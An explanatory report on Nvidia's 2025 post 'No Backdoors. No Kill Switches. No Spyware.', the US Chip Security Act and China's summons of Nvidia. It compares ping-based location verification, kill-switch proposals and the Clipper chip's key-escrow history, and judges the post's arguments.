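# Nvidia's 2025 post "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." and the dispute over controls in AI chips

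## What led to the post and what it says

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, published a short post on its blog titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its author, David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, denied that Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls and argued against proposals to build such controls into them. At the time, members of the US Congress wanted exported chips to include a way to check their location. China's internet regulator had just asked Nvidia whether someone abroad could track or shut down the chips it sells in China.

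The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations in parallel. The data-centre versions train and run AI models, and US officials fear that the same computing power could help China's military. Presidents Biden and Trump have therefore both tightened export controls, which forbid sales of the chips to certain countries or require a licence for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. Nvidia's revenue from China was $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, or 13% of its sales, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). After Washington restricted advanced AI chips in late 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20, for Chinese customers.

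Banned chips still reach China, mostly through third countries. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000, enough to go straight into a data centre. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China this way within three months. BIS has few people to trace these shipments and little information to start from. Tim Fist, a former engineer and the director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the bureau "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they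 are overseas.

### Proposals before 2025

Fist had been working on a remedy since at least January 2024, when he, Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers introduced what they called "on-chip governance" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Researchers now more often use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for features in or next to a chip that help verify or enforce rules about where or how someone uses it. The three argued that export controls on their own have to be very broad to work, and that broad controls hurt American firms and encourage other countries to build supply chains without them.

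Some of their proposals went well beyond checking a chip's location. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) reported for Wired that a government or an international regulator could issue each chip a licence that must be renewed periodically, and could cut off AI training by refusing to renew it. The report also proposed an incentive for the industry. According to the summary by IAPS, which worked on the report with CNAS, the Commerce Department should use advance market commitments, which are promises that chips with the right security features will have a market.

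RAND, a large policy research organisation, took up the same bargain in a 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The full title, as listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from export classifications that otherwise cover them. On this view, a chip that could provide proof of how its owner used it might be sold to buyers whom the rules now exclude. The idea was therefore partly a way to sell more chips abroad.

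### From the Chip Security Act to the Chinese summons

The dispute began on 5 May 2025, when Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was preparing a bill to track chips, so that they stay where their export licences allow, and to stop unlicensed chips from booting. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Stopping a chip from booting would be harder.

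Later that week Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of eight, including Foster, followed in the House on 15 May. The bill would require location verification, a way to check that a chip is where it should be. It would not require a kill switch, as Transformer points out, so Congress was not considering Foster's second aim. Newspapers continued to mention the idea, however, and Chinese writers later returned to it.

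Two days later in Taipei, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). He argued that the newest systems are too large to smuggle easily (a Grace Blackwell system, with up to 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons) and that customers know the rules and police themselves. Weight is a weak argument against the kind of smuggling Grunewald describes, in which the goods travel as ordinary freight. It is weaker still for older products such as the H100, which vendors at a market in Shenzhen were selling openly. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* presented the bill as a reply to Huang, challenging him to prove that there was no diversion.

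The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April but allowed them again in July, and Nvidia promptly ordered 300,000 of the chips from its manufacturer in Taiwan, an order worth about $3.6 billion according to Asia Times. But the White House also published its AI Action Plan in July, which recommended that officials "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to make sure that the chips are not in "countries of concern". The recommendation was not a mandate, but it put the executive branch behind an idea that only Congress and think tanks had promoted until then.

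On 21 July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign-made chips might contain backdoors, ways into a system that bypass its normal security. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip and told it to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The regulator justified the summons by saying that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" functions in exported chips, and that "experts in the US AI field" had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature.

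The regulator did not name these experts or mention any think tank or report. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), a state media report from the same day, hints at a source. It placed the line about American experts directly before Foster's remark that the technology was readily available, in nearly the same words Reuters had used in May. If the Reuters report was the source, the regulator overstated it, since Foster and the experts had called only the tracking technology ready. The claim about remote shutdown might also come from the CNAS report, which discussed expiring licences, but nothing in the statement shows this.

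A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but Nvidia had reason to worry about what might follow. In 2023 the same regulator put the American memory-chip maker Micron through a formal security review. Micron failed, and some operators of critical infrastructure removed it from their supply chains. Geopolitechs said a similar review of Nvidia was likely if Washington kept pressing for location checks and the company failed to convince the regulator. Within hours of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company's chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese five days after the summons.

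### The text of the post

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opens with a list of places where people rely on GPUs: CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic management, self-driving cars, supercomputers, television broadcasting, casino machines and game consoles. Most readers would not want a stranger switching off many of these. The post mentions the large data centres that worry policymakers who write export controls only in passing, as "AI infrastructure".

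Reber then writes that some "pundits and policymakers" want hardware kill switches or built-in controls that can remotely disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. He adds that some people suspect such things already exist, and replies to both groups that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Reber argues first from computer security. He writes that a built-in control of this kind would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He recalls Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary computer processors that could let a program read data it had no right to see. Researchers made them public in 2018, and governments and industry hurried to remove them. He says the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. He also says good practice is "defense in depth", which means using several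 layers of protection so that the failure of one cannot bring down the system, whereas a kill switch is a single point of failure.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. It encrypted communications strongly but gave the government access through key escrow, which let officials obtain a copy of each device's key. Researchers found serious flaws in the design. Reber writes that the escrow system also gave adversaries a central target, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

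Supporters of chip controls sometimes point to "find my phone" and remote wiping, features that most people accept on their own devices. Reber replies that these are optional software features under the user's control. He says Nvidia has always supported such software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching, as long as the customer knows and agrees. This exception became relevant in December 2025, when the company announced monitoring software that could also verify a chip's location. Reber considers a hardware kill switch different because it is a permanent flaw that the user cannot remove. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides that the owner should not be driving. He ends by repeating that there are no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and adds that there never will be.

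The post leaves out much of the dispute. Reber does not mention China, the H20 or the Chip Security Act, and he never uses the word "location". He therefore does not discuss the one control that the pending bill would have required, or the first of the two functions that the Chinese regulator had complained about. The closest he comes is "spyware", a word he uses in the title and the last paragraph but neither defines nor discusses. The title on Nvidia's Chinese blog uses *jiankong ruanjian*, "monitoring software", which is closer to the regulator's complaint about tracking than "spyware" is. It also makes the denial broader, because it could cover the kind of performance-monitoring software that the post itself commends.

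### One text for Washington and Beijing

Press coverage differed on whom Reber was addressing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* emphasised the appeal to US policymakers to drop their proposals, though it also mentioned the summons. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) presented the post as an attempt to reassure Chinese regulators and the public. Both readings fit the text. Reber argues from trust in US technology, the record of US industry, and the nation's economic and security interests, but his denial could also reassure a Chinese official who ignored those arguments.

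The same assumption would explain the omissions, though this is an inference from the circumstances. If Reber had answered China by name, his critics in Congress could have said that the company was taking its policy from Beijing. Attacking location verification would have set Nvidia against the White House, which had just endorsed studying it and whose permission Nvidia needed for the H20 trade. He also could not easily have told the Chinese that location checks were impossible because, according to Transformer, Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data. He could oppose secret kill switches in the same words in Washington and Beijing, but this was largely irrelevant to the bill, which did not require a kill switch.

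Criticism in the Chinese press continued after the post. On 10 August Yuyuantiantan, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). This article does name an American think tank, CNAS, and cites its report *Secure, Governable Chips* for the claim that leading firms, including Nvidia, already sell chips with many of the functions that on-chip governance needs. It lists licences that lock a chip when they lapse, location checks, monitoring of use and limits on large clusters. It also discusses incentives proposed in the report to make chip controls attractive to industry, including looser export rules for low-risk Chinese customers. It concludes that Washington's decision to let the H20 into China is itself a reason to suspect that the chip might be compromised.

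Yuyuantiantan describes what a designer could do, such as setting the power management to shut the chip down after 500 hours of use, but it reports no test that found such a feature in the H20. The article appeared ten days after the summons, so it cannot show that the CNAS report prompted the regulator to act. It does show how quickly a policy paper written for Washington could be used in Beijing.

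In the state-run Global Times, Ma and Wu (2025), in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many tricks for installing 'backdoors' in chips"), also quoted Nvidia's passage on the Clipper chip as proof that American agencies had planted backdoors before. A Xinhua commentary that a reader reposted on 17 August, *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (2025), described the Chip Security Act as a push for "hardware kill switches" and for disabling chips without the user's consent. The bill required neither, though the description is close to Reber's account of what he opposed. Ma and Wu also cited a recent statement by Liu Xinran, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, that outsiders could not readily check Nvidia's denial because most of the H20's design is secret and its key drivers and firmware are closed.

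## What separates a backdoor, a kill switch, spyware and a location check

Backdoors, kill switches and spyware, which Reber rejected together, work differently from one another and from a location check. Five questions help distinguish them: Is the feature secret? Who controls it? Can it disable the chip? What data leaves the chip? Can the owner refuse it?

A backdoor is usually hidden from the system's owner, but it need not be. The US government announced the Clipper chip, and people still call its key escrow a backdoor. A kill switch lets someone other than the user disable a chip, often remotely. It is still a kill switch if the sales contract mentions it. Spyware is software that collects and sends data about a user without the user's knowledge or consent, so software that collects the same data with both is not spyware. Location verification only establishes where a chip is.

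| | Secret? | Who controls it? | Can it disable the chip? | What data leaves the chip? | Can the owner refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Usually | Whoever knows the way in | Depends on the access it gives | Depends on the access it gives | Rarely, since few owners know of it |
| Kill switch | Not necessarily | Someone other than the user | Yes | Possibly none | No, if it is to work |
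| Spyware | Usually | Whoever planted it | Not by itself | Data about the user | No |
| Ping-based location check | No | The owner installs the software; someone else runs the servers | No | A signed proof of identity, which the server times | Depends on the law |

The categories can overlap, since a hidden kill switch may also be a backdoor. A location check that works as its supporters describe is not a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, argues that the location-check software would be transparent, could not slow or stop a chip, and would reveal nothing about the models or data on it.

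The group also says the chip's owner would control the software, which is harder to reconcile with a legal requirement. A smuggler could switch the check off, so the requirement has to set a consequence for failing to respond, such as a report to BIS or a visit from an inspector. The check still differs from a kill switch because the chip keeps working in the meantime.

### How a ping-based check works

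Ping-based location verification bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing the chip's signed reply. Grunewald, who described the method to Transformer, calls the trusted machines "landmark servers". A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, typically a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware. This is a form of attestation, a signed statement that proves a chip's identity or state.
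3. The server receives the reply, stops the clock and checks the signature. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance. Because the signal travels out and back, the chip can be no farther away than the signal's speed multiplied by half the delay.

Suppose a chip's licence places it in Singapore, and a landmark there gets the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request. The signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way, and signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 600 km. A cautious official would allow 900 km by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, since a radio link can be faster than fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would need at least 17 milliseconds. Even from Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore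 at about 2,000 km, a reply would need about 13.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay only enlarges the area in which the chip might be. A slow reply therefore proves very little, because the chip might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore behind a congested network. GPS would give an exact position, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer.

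### Accuracy and limits

Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). Over fibre, a bound that tight needs a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including any time the chip takes to sign, so the landmark would have to be close to the data centre. The Heritage Foundation claims only country-level precision, which is enough for Singapore but less helpful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, and a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came within about 0.9 milliseconds.

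More landmark servers give tighter bounds on a chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that found good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 of them. Transformer reports that IAPS expects 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost might be lower, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers from Google's cloud.

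Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ping-based checks with the alternatives in a 2026 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They reviewed physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four of their criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the findings to Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

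They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and ping-based checks. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar. This result covers only relative cost in a model, so BIS cannot use it to estimate what share of smuggled chips the checks would catch. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the ping-based method has "serious limitations" and that inspections remain useful for following up the leads it produces. He also said nobody could know how much smuggling it would deter.

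Some of the limits follow from the design. The landmark locates the key, so a smuggler who copied the key out of a chip could leave a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. That would look suspicious, but some legitimate data centres are "air-gapped" (not connected to the internet) and could not answer either. They would have to be checked another way, such as by inspection.

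A location ping also reveals little about how a chip is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on where a chip ends up from checks on who uses it and for what.

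### Designs that can stop a chip

A location check becomes a kill switch if the chip stops working when the check fails. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, discusses one such design, region locking, in which a chip disables itself if it cannot verify that it is in a permitted place. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* defines a similar idea, geofencing, as limiting a chip's behaviour within and outside set boundaries, and lists it separately from ping-based checks.

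Region locking doesn't have to be secret or send out more data than an ordinary ping. But whoever runs the landmarks could disable a chip by refusing to answer it, and a network fault could disable an honest owner's chip. With an ordinary location check, an official would have to find out why a reply was late, but a region-locked chip would already have stopped.

In 2025, James Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are harder to classify. Their design puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors how the owner uses the chip and applies rules that the parties to an agreement can update. Depending on those rules, it might only certify that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or it could block the run, which would make it a kill switch for that use.

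The designers want the whole system to be open source so that a buyer or a rival government could inspect it. They also want it to prove claims about a chip's use without exposing the underlying data. If it worked as intended, it would be neither a backdoor nor spyware. The owner's position would still depend on who could change the rules. A government that had agreed to the rules and could veto changes would be in a very different position from a customer who received each update from the US government.

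Petrie's "embedded off-switches" are kill switches by design. He proposed building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip, each able to stop the chip from working unless it receives a valid licence. A block generates a random number and checks that the licence carries a matching signature, so an old licence won't work. An attacker would have to defeat a very large number of blocks. Whoever signs the licences controls whether the chip works, and the owner cannot opt out. The expiring licences in the CNAS report and Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from booting are also kill switches. Petrie's paper came out in September 2025, a month after Nvidia's post, so Reber cannot have been answering it, but it confirms that some researchers wanted what he opposed.

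### What the Chip Security Act would have required

The U.S. Senate version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, had two stages. In the first, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using whatever techniques were then feasible. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The bill neither required a kill switch nor ruled one out.

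The second stage was more open-ended. The Secretary had a year to assess further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and another two years to require any that were found appropriate. A method of modifying a smuggled chip's functionality could well be a kill switch. Foster's second aim therefore remained in the legislation as something for the Commerce Department to study and perhaps impose.

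The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, three weeks before Nvidia's post, includes a clause under which nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermines its cybersecurity. (An ANS, or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill.) Nor does the Act direct the Secretary to mandate hardware-based location verification. Exporters could use ping-based checks, but periodic on-site audits or certifications by an American company in control of the chips could also suffice.

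Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who led the bill in the House, prepared a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August, kept the exclusion but dropped the studies of workload verification and of modifying smuggled chips. It was still a discussion draft, with the drafters' questions left in brackets.

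The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the committee's version requires security mechanisms that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, so an exporter might comply without adding any feature to the chip. However, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), issued the day before the vote to urge members to support the bill, referred to "technical security measures".

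Huizenga offered a fuller text on 28 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which is probably close to what the committee passed. It has the same three options as the budget office's summary, and uses "attestations" where the 2025 drafts had "certifications". It still excludes kill switches and geofencing. The Secretary must first study the options, and may then require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The purpose of the mechanisms has narrowed from verifying a chip's location to verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", chiefly a country under a US arms embargo.

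Supporters overstate what the exclusion does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause names only kill switches and geofencing, and it doesn't prohibit either. It is a rule of construction, a provision that guides how officials and courts read a law, and it states that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require such features. The June text also leaves the Secretary's powers under other laws intact.

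The group's claim that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report is similarly weak. Every version of the bill from May 2025 to June 2026 lets the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. A foreign customer would therefore have reason to expect that the US government might see the data, though a location check would not be spyware, since the law would be public.

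On 5 August 2025, Reber had grounds for writing in Nvidia's post that some policymakers wanted a kill switch. The bill before Congress was still the May version, which did not exclude kill switches and had a second stage that could lead to one. Foster had spoken publicly of stopping unlicensed chips from booting, and Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* reported that he expected Nvidia to build in a "kill switch".

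The July draft weakens his complaint only if Nvidia knew about it. The draft seems to have reached the House Rules Committee's website in late August, and there is no evidence that it was public earlier. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, Huizenga said it had benefited from "industry feedback", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Nvidia may have seen drafts in the summer of 2025, but his remark does not establish that. The complaint was fair as a warning about where the May bill could lead, but much less fair as an objection to the bill once the exclusion was public.

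### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia itself had sold chips with a restriction that the user did not choose. In February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards made for video games, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. It sold separate processors to miners. The chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer operates the card) checked one another to stop users from removing the limit. In May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made cards of several other models, with a label on the box, but did not limit cards already sold.

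The limiter was not a backdoor, since Nvidia announced it and it gave nobody a way into the user's computer. It was not spyware either, since it did not need to send any data out. It was closer to a kill switch, because Nvidia set the restriction and the owner could not properly refuse it except by buying another card. But the card still worked, even for mining, and Nvidia could not turn off a particular customer's card. The same rule applied to every card of that type from the day of sale. In Reber's comparison with cars, the limiter was more like a factory-set speed limit than a dealer's remote control for the parking brake.

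A restriction can be public, harmless to privacy and well short of a kill switch and still take control away from the owner, as the limiter did. The exclusion in the Chip Security Act is broad enough to cover the limiter, since it extends to any mechanism that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality". Reber's defence of optional software does not apply to the limiter, because buyers had a choice only before the purchase.

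In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver that removed the limit on some RTX 3060 cards, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass the limit completely.

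## The post's arguments, premise by premise

Reber gives four arguments against built-in controls: they are insecure, the Clipper chip shows that they fail, they work without the user's consent, and they would make foreign buyers lose trust in American technology. He aims all four at backdoors and kill switches, but journalists also read them as a case against location checks, as in BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*. An argument that is strong against a kill switch may be weak against a location check, so the arguments need to be judged separately for each control.

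### Security

The security argument has three premises:

1. A built-in control that can disable a GPU remotely is a way in that attackers can find and use.
2. If the control is in the hardware, nobody can patch it after the chip leaves the factory.
3. GPUs run systems that people depend on, such as medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

Reber concludes that nobody should build such a control.

This is a strong argument against kill switches, though the danger depends on the design. If a chip stops when it receives a signed command, a thief who steals the signing key can stop every chip that obeys it. If a chip stops when its licence expires, as in the CNAS and Petrie proposals, the thief can only issue licences and keep smuggled chips running. But an attacker who took the licensing service offline for long enough would shut down honest owners' chips. Longer licences would reduce that risk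 but give smugglers more time. In both designs one failure could stop many chips at once, which is Reber's point about single points of failure.

The danger is real because Foster is still pursuing his second aim. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operators of advanced GPUs to hold a licence, which would be checked before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

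The premise about patching is weaker. Spectre and Meltdown, Reber's own examples, were hardware flaws, and companies reduced the danger with software and firmware updates, though these caused some loss of speed. Nvidia might know how to turn off a mandatory kill switch with an update but have no legal right to do so.

The best objection to the whole argument is that owners already depend on Nvidia in much the same way. Its recent data-centre GPUs hold secret keys for attestation and run firmware that Nvidia has signed. In July 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argued in *The Chip Security Act* that a standard firmware update could add location checks even to GPUs already abroad. If so, someone who stole Nvidia's signing key, or a government that put pressure on the company, might use an update to disable the GPUs. Reber could reply that owners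 decide when to install an update and can test it on a few machines first. They would have no such chance with a kill switch, so it would still add to the risk.

A location check adds much less risk, because nothing in the exchange with the landmark server can stop the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check would run separately from the customer's computations, over the channels Nvidia already uses for attestation. The main danger is a bug in the surrounding software, which runs on the owner's server and communicates with the outside world. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that "calling home" gives attackers an opening for surveillance or sabotage. This risk is real but ordinary for networked software, and the supplier can patch such bugs.

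Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a fuller case that mandatory mechanisms add risk. Writing about the original bill, he notes that manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. A foreign attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might therefore be able to locate the chips in American government and military systems. The attacker might even disable chips, and people could die if a hospital had no backup. Older chips would keep their flaws after the rules changed. O'Grady bases the warning about disabled chips on the Senate bill's study of ways to modify smuggled chips and on a RAND proposal to limit how much processing a chip can do before its user must renew a licence.

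Later drafts resolve much of this. The June 2026 House text no longer includes the study of modifying smuggled chips, and none of its requirements apply to chips inside the United States. An American military data centre would not have to run the software. O'Grady's worry about location data still applies to allies, because anyone who broke into the Secretary's record of exported chips would learn where those allies keep their AI hardware. One safeguard is also weaker. The July 2025 House draft excluded mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but the 2026 text excludes only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

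Because of the security argument, supporters of location checks also face a trade-off. Software checks are safer for the chip's owner because the supplier can patch them, but the Foundation for American Innovation concedes that they are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. If Congress later required hardware checks to stop smugglers from cheating, Reber's objection to permanent flaws would apply to location checks too.

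The bill now leaves out most of the devices mentioned at the top of the post. The June 2026 text does not require mechanisms for chips "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", which should exclude scanners, consoles and casino machines. The July 2025 draft had a similar exclusion, but the bill that was public when Reber wrote did not. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that the public bill covered some high-end consumer GPUs. The June 2026 text still covers foreign supercomputers built with data-centre GPUs, and a cloud service that a foreign hospital might use to analyse its scans.

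None of these texts is law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December 2026 for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, and that lawmakers on the committee want them in the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that senators have considered adding to the defence bill.

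### History

Reber argues that a kill switch would fail for the same reasons the Clipper chip did. The strength of this comparison depends on what Clipper's flaws were.

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the best-known one. He explains the system in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). It worked as follows:

1. Before two Clipper chips exchanged encrypted data, they sent each other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for that session, itself encrypted with a key unique to the chip (80 bits), and a checksum for detecting invalid blocks (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
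2. Police who tapped the line used the family key to read the serial number.
3. Two escrow agencies each gave the police one share of that chip's unique key. The police combined the shares, recovered the session key and decrypted the conversation.

To stop users from leaving out the block, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a valid one. But the receiver did not have the sender's unique key, so it could check only the checksum, not whether the session key in the block was genuine. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks on a chip until it accepted one, then send that block to the other party. The two could then communicate with the full strength of Clipper's encryption, and the block would be useless to the police.

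Blaze tested this on a card that the National Security Agency had given him, which contained a related chip, and published the result in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already replied to a draft of the paper on 2 June 1994, in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST quoted Blaze's statement that none of his methods would "permit an attacker to discover the contents of encrypted traffic". It also stressed that the search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call, though an email sender could easily wait. NIST added that government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the police access.

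Blaze sent data through the chip's normal interface and did not tamper with any software. His method helped users avoid surveillance; it did not help outsiders eavesdrop. Reber, however, writes in the post that researchers found flaws that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". O'Grady makes the same mistake more plainly when he writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Blaze's finding is good evidence that people can evade a mandatory control on a device in their own hands, but poor evidence that outsiders will break in.

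Reber has better support for his claim that the system created a central target. Blaze agrees that the growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers, though he reports no break-in, and few people ever used Clipper. American telephone networks offer a better example. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to build in a way to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information that American authorities had requested under court orders. A kill switch would carry a similar risk, and an intruder could stop machines as well as read data.

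Blaze also attributes Clipper's failure partly to cost, which Reber doesn't mention. By the 1990s software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, but Clipper required a special chip. AT&T, the only company to produce a full product based on the system, sold its telephone device for over $1,000. The government tried to make up for this by buying many of the devices and letting companies export Clipper products freely, while other strong encryption needed a special licence.

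CNAS and RAND later suggested incentives for AI chips much like those offered for Clipper: a guaranteed market and looser export rules. Clipper failed commercially despite these incentives because customers had a cheap software alternative. No buyer can download a substitute for an Nvidia GPU, so Clipper's failure is a poor guide to how buyers of AI chips would respond.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the comparison between Clipper and location checks altogether. It argues that ping-based checks need no new hardware, cannot read a customer's data and would be part of an open process run by companies. The point about data is the most important, because the government designed Clipper to let police read conversations, whereas a ping gives only a rough location. The claim of openness needs more support. The government also announced Clipper publicly, but it kept the cipher secret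 until 1998, so outsiders could not examine it properly. A location check would be more open in that respect only if its developer published the method and the code.

A location check would not have to repeat Clipper's mistake either, because a landmark server can verify a chip's full signature instead of a 16-bit checksum. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to copy the key or keep the chip offline. Clipper's example therefore raises more doubt about whether location checks would work than about whether they would be safe. A kill switch, by contrast, is dangerous to honest owners, and smugglers would also have plenty of time to find a way around it, as cryptocurrency miners did with Nvidia's own limiter.

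### Consent

Reber accepts optional monitoring software but not hardwired controls, which work whether or not the user agrees. The obvious objection is that smugglers will decline to use the software, so it would confirm the location only of chips whose owners have nothing to hide. The Heritage Foundation made this point in May 2026, when it said that Nvidia already offered customers location monitoring but a requirement to use it was still missing.

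A seller can answer the objection by making consent a condition of sale, as Nvidia has begun to do. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that since 30 November 2026 Nvidia has required neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. These customers know about the software and agree to it, so Nvidia can say it still respects consent. But the software is no longer optional in the way "find my phone" is, because a phone's owner can turn that feature off and keep the phone.

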